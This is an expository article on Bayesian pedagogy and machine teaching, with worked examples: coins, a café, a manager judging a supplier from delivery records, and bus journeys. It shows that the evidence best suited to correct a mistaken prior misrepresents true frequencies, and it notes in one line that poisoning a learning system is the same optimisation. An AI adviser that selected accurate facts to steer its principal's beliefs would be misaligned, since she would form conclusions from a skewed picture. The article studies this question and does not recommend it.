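# Bayesian pedagogy and machine teaching: choosing facts by their effect on a learner's existing beliefs

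## Learners with prior beliefs and teachers who choose their evidence

Bayesian pedagogy and machine teaching are related theories of how to choose evidence for a learner who already holds beliefs. Bayesian pedagogy, which comes from cognitive science, models a teacher who picks examples by predicting what a learner will conclude from them, and a learner who may know that the teacher is doing this. Machine teaching, which comes from computer science, seeks the set of training examples that brings a known learner to a chosen target with the least effort. Both assume that learners revise their degrees of belief by the rules of probability, so a teacher who knows a learner's current beliefs can calculate how any piece of evidence will change them.

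Such a calculation can be used to correct factual mistakes. An adviser, who may be a person or an AI system, often knows more facts than the principal (the person the adviser serves) has time to hear, so the adviser has to select some. The two theories can be used to calculate exactly which selection would do most to correct the principal's error. Whether an adviser should select facts on that basis is a separate and harder question.

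### Bayes' rule and the Beta prior

A learner in these models starts with a hypothesis space, the set of possibilities the learner considers at all. The degree of belief in a hypothesis *h* before the evidence arrives is its prior, P(*h*). The likelihood, P(*d* | *h*), is the probability of getting the evidence *d* if *h* were true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the degree of belief after the evidence:

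$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

In practice this means multiplying each prior by its likelihood and then rescaling so that the results sum to one.

*The Rational Basis of Representativeness* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Someone sees five tosses of a coin and considers three hypotheses: the coin is fair, it has two heads, or it is weighted to land heads 60% of the time. The priors are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The table compares five heads in a row with one particular sequence of three heads and two tails.

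| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of five heads | Posterior | Likelihood of the mixed sequence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.90 | 0.031 | 0.34 | 0.031 | 0.94 |
| Two-headed | 0.05 | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted | 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.06 |

A fair coin produces each of the two sequences with probability 1/32, yet five heads cut belief in the fair coin to about a third, while the other sequence raises it. The effects differ because the alternative hypotheses give the two sequences different probabilities. If the two-headed coin is removed from the hypothesis space, five heads lower belief in the fair coin only from 0.95 to 0.88. A learner with that smaller space would also never conclude that a coin had two heads, however many heads came up, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero.

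People follow Bayes' rule only roughly. Experimenters in the 1960s found that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but by too little. In 1972, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people can attend to the evidence but neglect the base rates that should shape their priors. Cognitive scientists who use Bayesian models mostly accept this. They treat the rule as a description of the problem a mind has to solve, and as a standard to compare people's reasoning against.

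Many beliefs concern a rate, such as how often a coin lands heads or how often patients respond to a drug. The hypothesis space is then every number between 0 and 1, and the usual prior is a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) gives each rate θ a density proportional to θ^(*a*−1)(1−θ)^(*b*−1), and its mean is *a*/(*a*+*b*). This prior is convenient because updating it only requires adding the number of successes to *a* and the number of failures to *b*. *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* describes this update for drug trials, where *x* responses among *n* patients turn Beta(*a*, *b*) into Beta(*a*+*x*, *b*+*n*−*x*).

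This makes it natural to read *a* and *b* as counts of past observations, even though the observations are imaginary. The textbook chapter *Hierarchical generalization* calls them "virtual flips". Statisticians who plan trials call them pseudo-observations. In *A Bayesian Treatment Selection Design for Phase II Randomised Cancer Clinical Trials*, a Beta(2, 8) prior represents the information from ten patients, with an expected response rate of 0.2. The total *a*+*b* determines how firmly the learner holds the belief. If someone starts at Beta(2, 2) and sees six heads in six tosses, they move to Beta(8, 2), and their estimate of the rate of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If they start at Beta(20, 20), the same six heads raise their estimate from 0.5 to only 0.57. A person may hold a belief as firmly as if they had made ten observations, when it is based on one bad experience and a rumour, and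 it will still take real observations to outweigh it.

### Three ways evidence can reach a learner

The likelihood also depends on an assumption about how the evidence reached the learner. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) distinguish three such assumptions in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, and a variant of their example shows how much the choice among them can affect the learner's conclusion. A room contains 20 objects, including ten animals, four of which are cats. A learner thinks an unfamiliar word means either "cat" or "animal", with equal probability, and then hears someone apply it to a cat.

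Under weak sampling, the speaker picks any object in the room at random and then says truthfully whether the word applies to it. Under both meanings, the chance of picking that cat was 1 in 20 and the label would have been "yes", so the learner stays at 50–50 between them.

Under strong sampling, the speaker picks at random from the things the word is true of. The chance of picking that cat is 1 in 4 if the word means "cat" and 1 in 10 if it means "animal", so belief in "cat" rises to 0.71. After three such draws, all of them cats, it rises to 0.94, because the absence of dogs and birds is evidence against "animal". People seem to reason somewhat like this. Shafto and colleagues cite experiments by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum in which children and adults applied a new word more broadly after one example than after three.

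Pedagogical sampling assumes that examples come from a teacher who knows a word's meaning and wants the learner to infer it. The teacher chooses examples in proportion to how strongly they lead the learner to the right hypothesis. A teacher of the word "animal" would be unlikely to show three cats, even though all three are valid examples, because a cat, a fish and a bird would rule out far more alternatives. If the learner knows that a teacher chose the examples, three cats are therefore stronger evidence that the word means "cat" than three cats drawn at random would be. The equations are circular, since the teacher's choice depends on the learner's inference and vice versa, but they have solutions.

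Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, imagine a newcomer looking for the best coffee in Paris. A tourist buys a cup at one café. A woman from the newcomer's neighbourhood buys one at a second café, far from home. At a third, another neighbour buys a cup, catches the newcomer's eye and nods at the coffee. The newcomer sees someone buy coffee each time, but the tourist probably chose at random, the first neighbour may have had a reason for her choice or may have been in a hurry, and the second neighbour meant to pass something on. The third purchase is the most informative because the nod shows that the neighbour wanted the newcomer to notice the coffee.

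A naive learner treats chosen evidence as a random sample, while an aware learner accounts for how the teacher chose it. The two can form quite different beliefs from the same evidence.

### Where the theories came from

Computer scientists took up teaching as a mathematical problem before psychologists gave it a Bayesian form. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, which reached a journal in 1995, measured how hard a class of concepts is to teach by what they named its teaching dimension. For each concept, find the shortest list of labelled examples that rules out every other concept in the class; the teaching dimension is the length of the longest of these shortest lists. (Ayumi Shinohara and Satoru Miyano had arrived independently at a similar idea.)

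Suppose, as in one of Goldman and Kearns's constructions, that there are 100 items and the possible concepts are "all the items are good" and, for each item, "all are good except this one". A teacher can convey "all except item 37" with a single example, item 37 itself. To convey "all are good", the teacher must go through all 100 items, since each example eliminates just one rival. If "all are good" is removed from the class, the teaching dimension falls from 100 to 1. As with the coins, the work a teacher has to do depends on what else the learner thinks possible, but the teaching dimension doesn't take degrees of belief into account. Goldman and Kearns required the examples to succeed with any learner who discards hypotheses that conflict with them, partly to stop teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code, so knowing what a particular learner finds plausible doesn't help their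 teacher.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths introduced degrees of belief when they asked what makes something a good example of a category. They proposed that a good example raises the odds of the hypothesis against its alternatives, and they measured this by the logarithm of the ratio of the example's likelihood under the hypothesis to its average likelihood under the alternatives. For the fair coin above, the mixed sequence scores 0.59 and the five heads −2.85. They also asked 138 students to rate how well samples of three "widgets" represented a factory's output. The students preferred a sample with about the same spread as the whole output (7.1 out of 10) to one bunched tightly around the average (5.2), although the bunched sample was more probable. This fits the measure, under which the best sample from a bell-shaped population has the same mean and variance as the population. In that case, the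 evidence that works best on the learner also represents the population accurately. However, the derivation assumes that the learner has no prior leaning toward any particular mean, which is not true of a learner with a mistaken prior.

In 2008 Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman put teacher and learner into a single model and tested it with teaching games, in which some people choose examples and others guess the concept from them. Shafto, Goodman and colleagues (2010) summarise the central step in *Prior expectations in pedagogical situations*. Instead of assuming random sampling, the learner assumes that the teacher favours data that tend to produce belief in the correct hypothesis. The learner can then draw stronger conclusions from the same examples. In the games, people's inferences differed between teaching and seemingly random settings much as the model predicted.

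*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) gave machine teaching a general form, in which the teacher minimises the sum of the learner's remaining error and the effort of teaching. The teaching dimension is a special case. Zhu's opening example is a learner who must find a threshold between 0 and 1, below which items are white and above which they are black. With random examples, the error shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, so reaching an error of one in a thousand takes about a thousand items. A learner who chooses which items to ask about can halve the interval each time and needs about ten. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two, one just below it and one just above.

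That efficiency depends on strong assumptions. Zhu describes the teacher as "almost omnipotent" because it knows the truth, the learner's hypothesis space and how the learner will respond to any data. His naive learner updates as though the examples had arrived at random. The mathematics also does not require the target to be true. Zhu points out that an attacker who poisons examples to mislead a learning system faces the same optimisation problem as a teacher.

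### A manager, a supplier and twenty records

In an invented example, a manager believes that a supplier is usually late. Her prior for the rate of late deliveries is Beta(8, 2), as if she had seen ten deliveries and eight had been late. Her estimate is 0.8, and she is about 98 per cent sure that the rate is above one half. But the true rate is 0.3. She will hear from her adviser, then drop the supplier if her estimate is still above 0.5.

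The adviser knows the true rate and holds 20 accurate delivery records, 6 of late deliveries and 14 of on-time ones. The sample happens to match the true rate exactly. The adviser may choose which records to show but may not alter or invent any. Only the two counts affect a naive manager's beliefs, so the adviser chooses how many late records to show, from 0 to 6, and how many on-time ones, from 0 to 14. That gives 105 possible selections, including showing nothing and showing everything.

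One possible answer is the posterior-effect criterion, by which the best fact to give is the one that moves the learner's own posterior furthest toward the truth. It comes directly from the teacher's goal in Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, which is to choose the data that maximise the learner's belief in the correct hypothesis. For a rate, "toward the truth" could mean bringing the manager's estimate as near as possible to 0.3, or making her posterior density at 0.3 as high as possible, which is how Zhu's measure of error works. The two can differ, since her estimate may be accurate while her posterior is still widely spread.

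On either reading, the criterion calls for targeted evidence, meaning evidence chosen based on what the manager already believes. An adviser who followed it would show different records to a colleague of hers who thought the supplier was never late. The alternative is neutral evidence, such as all 20 records or a handful drawn at random, which is chosen without regard to what either of them believes.

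## How a teacher chooses examples in the Bayesian model of pedagogy

In pedagogical sampling, the teacher and the learner each reason about the other. Shafto and colleagues write one equation for each and solve them together.

### The two equations

The teacher knows that hypothesis *h* is true and shows the learner data *d* with probability

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto \big(P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)\big)^{\alpha}$$

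The quantity in brackets is the learner's posterior for the true hypothesis after seeing *d*. The teacher works it out for every example consistent with *h*, raises each result to the power α, and rescales them all to sum to one. The learner applies Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choices as the likelihood:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

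This is the aware learner, who asks how often someone teaching *h* would pick such data.

The number α measures how strongly the teacher favours the best example. When α is 0, the teacher is equally likely to choose any consistent example. When α is 1, the teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that would leave the learner 80 per cent sure of the truth as one that would leave the learner 40 per cent sure. In the limit as α goes to infinity, the teacher always picks the example that gives the truth its highest posterior, as the posterior-effect criterion requires. Shafto and colleagues consider that rule ideal only for a teacher who knows exactly how the learner thinks. Since real teachers may be wrong about this, the researchers prefer a less strict rule that also uses good but imperfect examples, and they set α to 1 in all their calculations.

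Fixed-point iteration is one way to solve the two equations together. It starts by assuming that the teacher picks at random, and works out what the learner would conclude from each example. It then works out what a teacher would choose for that learner, what a learner would conclude from that teacher's choices, and so on until another round changes nothing. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, proved that with equal priors and an α of 1 this process converges for any finite set of hypotheses and examples.

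The result of these rounds depends on the starting point. Suppose that two hypotheses both allow the same two examples. Teacher and learner could match each example to a different hypothesis in two ways, and both would satisfy the equations. Either would be a private code of the kind that Goldman and Kearns wanted to keep out of their theory. Starting from random choice prevents such codes here, because it favours neither one. Shafto and colleagues do not claim that people go through these rounds in their heads. The equations describe the result of good reasoning, which people may reach by a shortcut.

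### A case worked by hand

Suppose hypothesis A is "this café sells coffee and tea" and hypothesis B is "this café sells only tea". Example *a* is a cup of coffee, and example *b* is a cup of tea. The learner initially gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, and α is 1. Both examples are consistent with A, but only *b* is consistent with B, so a teacher who picked at random from the consistent examples would show *a* half the time if A were true and would always show *b* if B were true.

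In the first round, a learner who sees *a* is certain of A. A learner who sees *b* believes A with probability 1/3, because *b* had a probability of 1/2 under A and 1 under B. Someone teaching A weights each example by the belief in A it produces, which is 1 for *a* and 1/3 for *b*. The teacher therefore shows *a* with probability 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4.

In the second round, the learner expects the teacher to choose examples this way. Example *b* has a probability of 1/4 under A and 1 under B, so the learner's belief in A after seeing *b* falls to 1/5. The teacher of A then shows *a* with probability 1/(1 + 1/5), or 5/6. Each further round raises this probability.

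| Round | Belief in A after seeing *b* | Belief in B after seeing *b* | Chance that a teacher of A shows *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 6/7 | 7/8 |
| 10 | 1/21 | 20/21 | 21/22 |

In the limit, a teacher of A always shows the coffee, so a learner who is shown a cup of tea concludes B, that the café sells nothing else. The tea is still consistent with A, but a helpful teacher who knew about the coffee would have shown it.

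In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) solve the same case, but their learner starts by treating *b* as equally likely under both hypotheses. Their teacher shows *a* with probability 2/3, then 4/5, then 6/7, and reaches the same limit. They also prove that, with equal priors and as many examples as hypotheses, this kind of teaching ends in certainty only if there is exactly one way to match every hypothesis with a different example that it allows. In the café case, the only way is to match B with the tea and A with the coffee. Beliefs about rates don't meet this condition. A late delivery is possible at any rate of lateness above zero, so no record belongs to one rate alone, and even a perfect teacher and learner would be left with some doubt.

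In the café case, most of the benefit comes from the first round, and the learner doesn't have to be aware of the teacher to get it. If A is true, a naive learner's average belief in A is 0.67 after a random example and 0.83 after an example chosen by a first-round teacher. A higher α would raise this average further, because the first-round teacher shows *a* with probability 0.9 when α is 2 and always when α is infinite. Yang and colleagues point out that a single round with an infinite α is machine teaching.

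### Where the learner's starting belief enters

If the learner begins with a belief of 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, seeing *b* lowers the belief in A to (0.2 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1), or 1/9. A teacher of A therefore shows *a* with probability 1/(1 + 1/9), or 0.9. If the learner instead begins with 0.8 in A, belief in A after *b* is 2/3, and the teacher shows *a* with probability only 0.6. The truth and the available examples are the same in both cases, but the teacher is more likely to avoid the ambiguous example, *b*, when the learner initially favors B.

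Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, use a one-round version of the model that makes the role of the prior easy to see. With an α of 1, it simplifies to

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto \frac{P(d \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The numerator is the probability of the data under the true hypothesis, and the denominator is the probability the learner gave the data beforehand. A good example is therefore likely under the true hypothesis but unexpected by the learner.

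Suppose the manager thinks her supplier's rate of lateness is either 80 per cent or the true 30 per cent, and gives the true rate a probability of 0.1. Her adviser can show her one of the 20 records. A late delivery would lower her belief in the true rate to 0.04, and an on-time delivery would raise it to 0.28. With an α of 1, the adviser is therefore seven times as likely to pick a particular on-time record as a particular late one. Since 14 of the records are on time and 6 are late, he has a 94 per cent chance of showing her an on-time delivery, compared with 70 per cent if he drew at random. If she had already given the true rate a probability of 0.9, the chance would be 75 per cent. So even under the soft version of the rule, the evidence departs from the true frequencies, and it departs further when the learner is more mistaken.

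A strong prior can also limit how much a single example teaches an aware learner. The café learner, for instance, starts with a belief of 0.8 in A. If B is true, the teacher can show only tea. After one round of reasoning, the learner's belief in A falls to 2/3, and it never falls below 0.6, however many rounds follow. Because the learner leans so far toward A, they expect even a teacher of A to show tea fairly often, so tea never becomes a clear signal of B. If α were infinite, a teacher of A would never show tea, and one cup would be conclusive, but only to a learner who was sure that the teacher chose examples that strictly.

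Eaves and Shafto mainly wanted to make the calculation practical. The denominator takes a lot of computation because the teacher has to consider every way the learner might explain the data. They worked with a topic model, a statistical method that explains documents as mixtures of themes, each with its own typical words. There are 59,049 ways to sort just ten words into three themes, so they estimated the sum over these possibilities by sampling. In their simulations with three themes, documents from the teaching model left the learner with smaller errors than random documents did. The advantage was greatest when the learner saw few documents, and had mostly disappeared by the fourth. An adviser's choice of facts should likewise matter most when the principal has time for only a few.

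Another test of the method used synopses of 1,000 popular films. For a theme made up of words such as "war", "army" and "battle", the best teaching example was *Apocalypse Now*. The two synopses with the highest plain likelihood were *The Celebration* and *Mr. Nobody*, both dramas unrelated to war.

### Three teaching games

Shafto and colleagues used teaching games to test their model on three kinds of concept. The participants never met a partner, but teachers knew they were choosing examples for someone else, and some of the learners were told that a teacher had chosen the examples they saw.

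The rule-based concept was a rectangle on a square board. A teacher who could see the rectangle clicked on points to help a learner find it, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. The analysis covers trials with two points. To be certain of the rectangle from labelled points alone, a learner needs six points, two in opposite corners of the rectangle and one just outside each side. With two points from a helpful teacher, a learner can make a good guess. The model predicts that teachers will put inside points in opposite corners and outside points close to the edge, because those points rule out the most other rectangles.

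Seventy-three undergraduates took part, 18 of whom taught before they learned. Adjusted for area, 87 per cent of the teachers' inside points were in the corners, and 97 per cent of their outside points were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points in the corners, while learners without a teacher did not. The learners without a teacher picked their own points and so saw different evidence, which weakens the comparison.

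The prototype experiment avoids this problem. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 cards, each with a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, and chose three to teach someone how the lengths were distributed. Most of the lines were medium length, so a random draw would usually give three medium lines. The model predicts that a teacher will choose one short, one medium and one long line to show the centre and spread of the lengths. Nearly half of the students chose this combination, and the model fitted the students' choices far better than random sampling did.

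Another 84 people each saw three cards and rated how likely it was that new lines belonged to the same category. Some saw cards that a teacher had picked and others saw random ones. Separately, the experimenters told half of each group that a teacher had chosen the cards and the other half that the cards were random. People who believed a teacher had chosen the cards generalised less widely, whichever cards they saw. People who saw a teacher's cards but thought they were random generalised most widely. The model predicted the order of all four groups. A teacher's three cards give the extremes as much weight as the middle, although extreme lengths are rarer, so someone who thinks the cards are a random sample will conclude that the category is more varied than it is.

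In the causal experiment, 86 undergraduates worked with three made-up variables that could switch each other on. In a common-effect system, either of two variables can switch on the third. In a chain, one variable can switch on a second, which can switch on the third. In a common-cause system, one variable can switch on both of the others. The links usually worked but sometimes failed, and variables occasionally came on by themselves.

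Teachers chose two variables, or the same variable twice, to switch on in front of a learner. The model predicts they will switch on both causes in a common-effect system, the first and middle variables in a chain, and the single cause twice in a common-cause system. The correlations between the predictions and people's choices were 0.96, 0.94 and 0.97, though each was calculated across only the six possible pairs of actions.

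The learners then rated 12 possible systems after seeing evidence that fit more than one of them. For instance, the teacher switches on the same variable twice, and all three variables come on each time. A chain and a common cause both explain this. But a teacher with a chain in mind would have used the second turn to switch on the middle variable, so the learner should favour the common cause. People who had first been teachers themselves showed the predicted preference in all four such tests, and people who only learned from a teacher showed it in two. People without a teacher showed a preference in one test, and it was smaller.

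Teaching first also helped learners in the rectangle game. Shafto and colleagues suggest that reasoning about a teacher who is reasoning about a learner is hard, and that people who have just taught can remember what they chose instead of working out what a teacher would choose. If so, many learners make only part of the inference the equations describe, even when they know a teacher chose the evidence.

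For correcting errors, the more important limit is that these experiments don't test whether people adjust their examples for a learner who starts out leaning toward a wrong hypothesis, as the adviser in the supplier example must. In all three experiments, Shafto and colleagues made every hypothesis equally likely at the start so that they could study the effect of sampling by itself. The results are still good evidence that people choose examples that separate the truth from its rivals.

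The model also applies to demonstrating a task. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked people to move across a grid to one of three goals. Some were told only to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner which goal it was. For two of the goals, one route indicated the goal more clearly than the other. People who were showing the goal took the clearer route on an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.1 for those who only had to reach it.

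In a second task the squares had colours, and some colours took away points. People who only had to score went straight to the finish, while people who were teaching made detours over the safe colours and sometimes went round in loops on them. These routes were inefficient, but they explained the task well. They even helped a standard learning algorithm designed to learn from someone who was only trying to score.

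### Human teachers and the necklace task

The games above mostly use examples that are simple parts of the thing being taught. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, studied a harder problem. Their participants played artisans who make necklaces of ten orange and green beads. Each village has three favourite motifs (patterns of two or three beads) and buys only necklaces that contain all three. The teacher, who knows the motifs, makes a single necklace from which an apprentice must work them out.

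There are 1,024 possible necklaces and 220 possible sets of motifs, and most necklaces fit more than one set. If the two colours are written as 0 and 1, the true motifs might be 000, 11 and 001. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three, but the first also fits 13 wrong sets and the second fits 46. A teacher in the pedagogical model is therefore more likely to choose the first necklace, while a teacher choosing at random is equally likely to choose either.

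In the first experiment, 151 people each made necklaces for 18 villages and could earn a bonus if learners did well with them. Ham and colleagues fitted α separately for each person. The pedagogical model explained the choices much better than a model that chose randomly among valid necklaces. It also explained why people's necklaces were simpler than random ones, meaning that a shorter description could reproduce them. The model does not reward simplicity directly, but it gives simple necklaces higher probability because there are usually fewer wrong ways to read them.

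But people made even simpler necklaces than the model did. For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, they tended to make 0010010100, which presents the motifs one after another from the left. The model gave a higher probability to 1000000101, where extra beads separate them. When Ham and colleagues added a preference for left-to-right order, the model fitted better than either the original model or the left-to-right preference alone. So people seem to have reasoned about what a learner would infer, and to have known something about learners that the original model didn't include.

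The second experiment tested how well the necklaces taught. Each of 295 learners saw 18 necklaces: six made by human teachers, six from the pedagogical model and six chosen at random. They weren't told which were which. Learners named the motifs and then made two new necklaces. They named more motifs correctly with the model's necklaces than with random ones, and more still with the human teachers' necklaces. When learners made new necklaces, only the human teachers' examples gave a clear advantage over random ones.

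Nobody did very well, because one necklace carries little information. On average, learners found about one of the three motifs. A simulated learner who applied Bayes' rule and assumed the necklace was chosen at random would have found 1.17. In 30 per cent of trials, learners named motifs that did not fit the necklace they saw, possibly because they weren't paying attention.

The most natural explanation of the gap is that the model was based on wrong assumptions about learners. Its necklaces suited someone who gives equal weight to every way of dividing up ten beads, but real learners seem to read from the left and do better with simple patterns. An example that is optimal for a mathematical learner may be only fairly good for a person, and a human teacher who better understands how people think can choose a better one. This is a practical problem for the posterior-effect criterion, because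 an adviser can calculate a fact's effect on the principal's beliefs only by assuming something about how she interprets facts, and he can't tell from the calculation whether that assumption is wrong.

The experiment doesn't establish how large this problem is. The model's necklaces were sampled using each person's fitted α, so learners did not always see the necklace that the model rated best. A version that chose its top-rated necklace more often might have taught better. Ham and colleagues also did not give learners any necklaces from the improved model with the left-to-right preference, so we don't know whether that preference explains the whole human advantage. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) fits Bayesian models of this family to the choices that language models make when teaching.

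### What the model assumes

The prior in the equations is the learner's, but both people have to know it. The teacher needs it to predict the learner's posterior, and the learner has to realise that the teacher is using it. The teacher does not have to share this prior. An adviser who knows that the manager wrongly thinks the supplier is usually late can put her prior into the equations and still choose evidence to teach her the truth. If he leaves her prior out or guesses it badly, he can't expect to find the best evidence.

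The teacher and learner also have to consider the same hypotheses. If the manager suspects that the supplier is late only in winter, and her adviser has never considered this, even carefully chosen records may not change her suspicion. If the truth is missing from her hypothesis space, no example can lead her to it, and the teacher's equation does not favor any example over another.

Finally, the teacher has to know the truth, because the equations contain no term for the teacher's own doubt. An adviser who wrongly believes that the supplier is late 10 per cent of the time will use them to choose the examples that lead the manager most efficiently to that wrong figure. The learner's equation also depends on the assumption that the teacher is trying to help. Shafto and colleagues suggest that a learner could instead estimate α from the examples to judge how helpful the teacher is, but they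 leave this for future work.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, call the shared assumptions common ground and accept that no two people's assumptions match exactly. They proved that if the teacher's idea of the priors and likelihoods is slightly wrong, the best teaching plan changes only slightly, as long as every hypothesis has a prior above zero. In simulations with 100 examples and 100 hypotheses, they altered 3 per cent of the entries in one person's version of the problem. Teachers and learners who reasoned through all the rounds coped better than those who stopped after one.

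Making the teacher and learner greedier, by raising α, had the opposite effect. It improved communication when the two agreed about the problem but made disagreements more harmful. In the extreme case, two people who differ about which example goes best with which hypothesis can misunderstand each other completely. This supports Shafto and colleagues' use of a soft rule and counts against applying the posterior-effect criterion strictly when the adviser is unsure what the principal believes.

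Wang and colleagues' result about small differences applies to errors in the teacher's picture of the learner. The theory still holds when the learner is badly wrong about the world, provided that the teacher knows it. Their proof doesn't cover a teacher who is badly wrong about the learner's beliefs, and human teachers often misjudge what their learners believe.

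## Optimal teaching of a learner whose prior is mistaken

Suppose that the adviser makes no such misjudgement. He knows the manager's exact prior and the true rate, and he knows that she is a naive learner who will treat whatever he shows her as a random sample. He can then use machine teaching to calculate which evidence to show her. When a learner's prior is mistaken and the evidence is limited, the calculation usually favours examples that misrepresent the truth.

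### Loss plus effort

In Zhu's formulation, the teacher chooses the set of examples *D* that minimises

$$\text{loss}(D) + \text{effort}(D)$$

The loss is how far the learner still is from the truth after seeing *D*. The effort includes preparing and delivering the examples, and the learner's work in absorbing them. Zhu usually sets the effort at a fixed amount *c* per example.

For the loss he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution *p* is from another distribution *q*, which adds up *q*(θ) log(*q*(θ)/*p*(θ)) over all the possibilities θ. Here *p* is the learner's posterior and *q* is the belief of someone who is certain of the truth, θ\*. Since *q* is 1 at θ\* and 0 everywhere else, only one term survives, and the loss is

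$$-\log P(\theta^* \mid D)$$

The loss is 0 for a learner who is certain of the truth, 0.69 for one who gives it a probability of 0.5, and 2.3 for one who gives it a probability of 0.1. For a continuous quantity such as a rate, the formula uses the posterior density at the truth, which can be greater than 1, so the loss can be negative. Zhu calls the sum of loss and effort the teaching impedance, and lower is better.

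If there is no penalty for effort, this is the posterior-effect criterion, with density measuring closeness to the truth. If each example carries a penalty of *c*, another is worth showing only when it multiplies the learner's posterior at the truth by more than *e*^*c*, which is about 1.35 when *c* is 0.3.

The effort term can also describe the learner's limitations. Zhu's threshold learner does best when the two items on either side of the threshold are as close together as possible, but a child might not be able to tell two very similar items apart. Zhu therefore sets the effort to a constant *c* divided by the gap between the items, which makes the best gap exactly *c*.

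Even a learner with no bias can learn most from atypical examples. In another of Zhu's cases, the learner knows that a quantity's average is either −1/4 or +1/4, considers the two equally likely, and assumes a variance of 1/2 either way. The true average is −1/4. Values near −1/4 are typical, but lower values are stronger evidence against +1/4, so a teacher who may use any value between −1 and 1 should show −1 every time. With a penalty of 0.1 per example, the best number to show is two, which raises the learner's belief in the truth from 0.5 to 0.88.

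### Teaching dimension as a special case

In symbols, Goldman and Kearns's teaching dimension for a class of concepts *C* is

$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|$$

where 𝒯(*c*) contains every list of labelled examples that fits the concept *c* and no other concept in the class. To get this from Zhu's problem, give the concepts equal priors and assume that each example either rules a concept out or leaves it untouched. The posterior for the true concept is then one divided by the number of concepts that remain, and the loss is the logarithm of that number. If examples are cheap enough, the teacher continues until only the truth remains, and the best set is the shortest list that achieves this. Zhu shows that a cost of one divided by the number of concepts is low enough.

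With 100 items, of which either all or all but one are good, the class contains 101 concepts. If all are good, the loss starts at 4.6. The first example rules out one rival concept and lowers the loss by only 0.01, while the hundredth rules out the last rival and lowers it by 0.69. Because later examples lower the loss more, stopping partway is never best. The teacher should show all 100 examples if the penalty per example is below about 0.046, and none if it is higher.

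No class of 101 concepts can be harder to teach than this one, because a teacher can always rule out each of the 100 rivals with one example. Yet the class is easy by the more common measure of difficulty, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. This is the size of the largest set of items that the concepts can label in every possible way, and it determines roughly how many random examples a learner needs to become approximately right. Here it is 1, since no concept marks two items as bad. A learner who wrongly believes "all except item 37" is still right about 99 of the 100 items, so becoming nearly right takes far fewer examples than becoming exactly right.

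Goldman and Kearns also constructed classes where teaching is the easier task. For instance, a class can have eight concepts, each with one item that is good under that concept alone, plus three items whose labels give the concept's number in binary. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is 3, but a teacher can identify any of the concepts with one example.

Finding the shortest list of examples can be difficult. Goldman and Kearns proved that it is equivalent to the set-cover problem, in which the goal is to cover a collection of objects with as few of the available sets as possible. Here the objects are the wrong concepts, and each example is the set of concepts it rules out. No known method solves every such problem quickly.

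When examples can rule out every rival hypothesis, the learner ends up assigning the truth a probability of 1 whatever it believed at first, provided that it gave the truth a prior probability above zero. A mistaken prior therefore doesn't change the final list. It matters when the evidence is only suggestive, such as a single late delivery.

### Why the best examples miss the truth

Suppose that someone believes a bus journey takes 16 minutes on average, when it really takes 10. Journeys vary around their average with variance σ², which the learner knows. The learner's prior for the average is a bell curve centred on μ₀ = 16, with variance σ₀². After *n* journeys that add up to *s* minutes, Bayes' rule gives a new bell curve with

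$$\text{mean} = \frac{(\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2)\,\mu_0 + s}{\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2 + n}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2 + n}$$

The ratio σ²/σ₀² is the number of imaginary journeys behind the prior, like *a*+*b* in a Beta distribution. Let it be 2.

The variance of the posterior depends on how many journeys the learner sees, but not on how long they took. Once the teacher has settled on a number, the only thing left to choose is where the curve is centred, and its height at the truth is greatest when the centre is at the truth. Setting the mean equal to the true average μ\* and solving for *s* gives

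$$s = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}(\mu^* - \mu_0) + n\mu^*$$

A representative set of examples would add up to *n*μ\*. The other term is prior compensation, which Zhu calls "overshoot". It shifts the examples away from the truth, in the direction opposite to the learner's error. With four journeys, the best total is 2 × (10 − 16) + 4 × 10 = 28 minutes, an average of 7. The learner's new estimate is then (2 × 16 + 28)/6 = 10 minutes, the true average. Four journeys averaging 10 minutes would have left the estimate at 12.

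| Journeys shown | Average of the best examples | Estimate if the examples average 10 instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 12 | 9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

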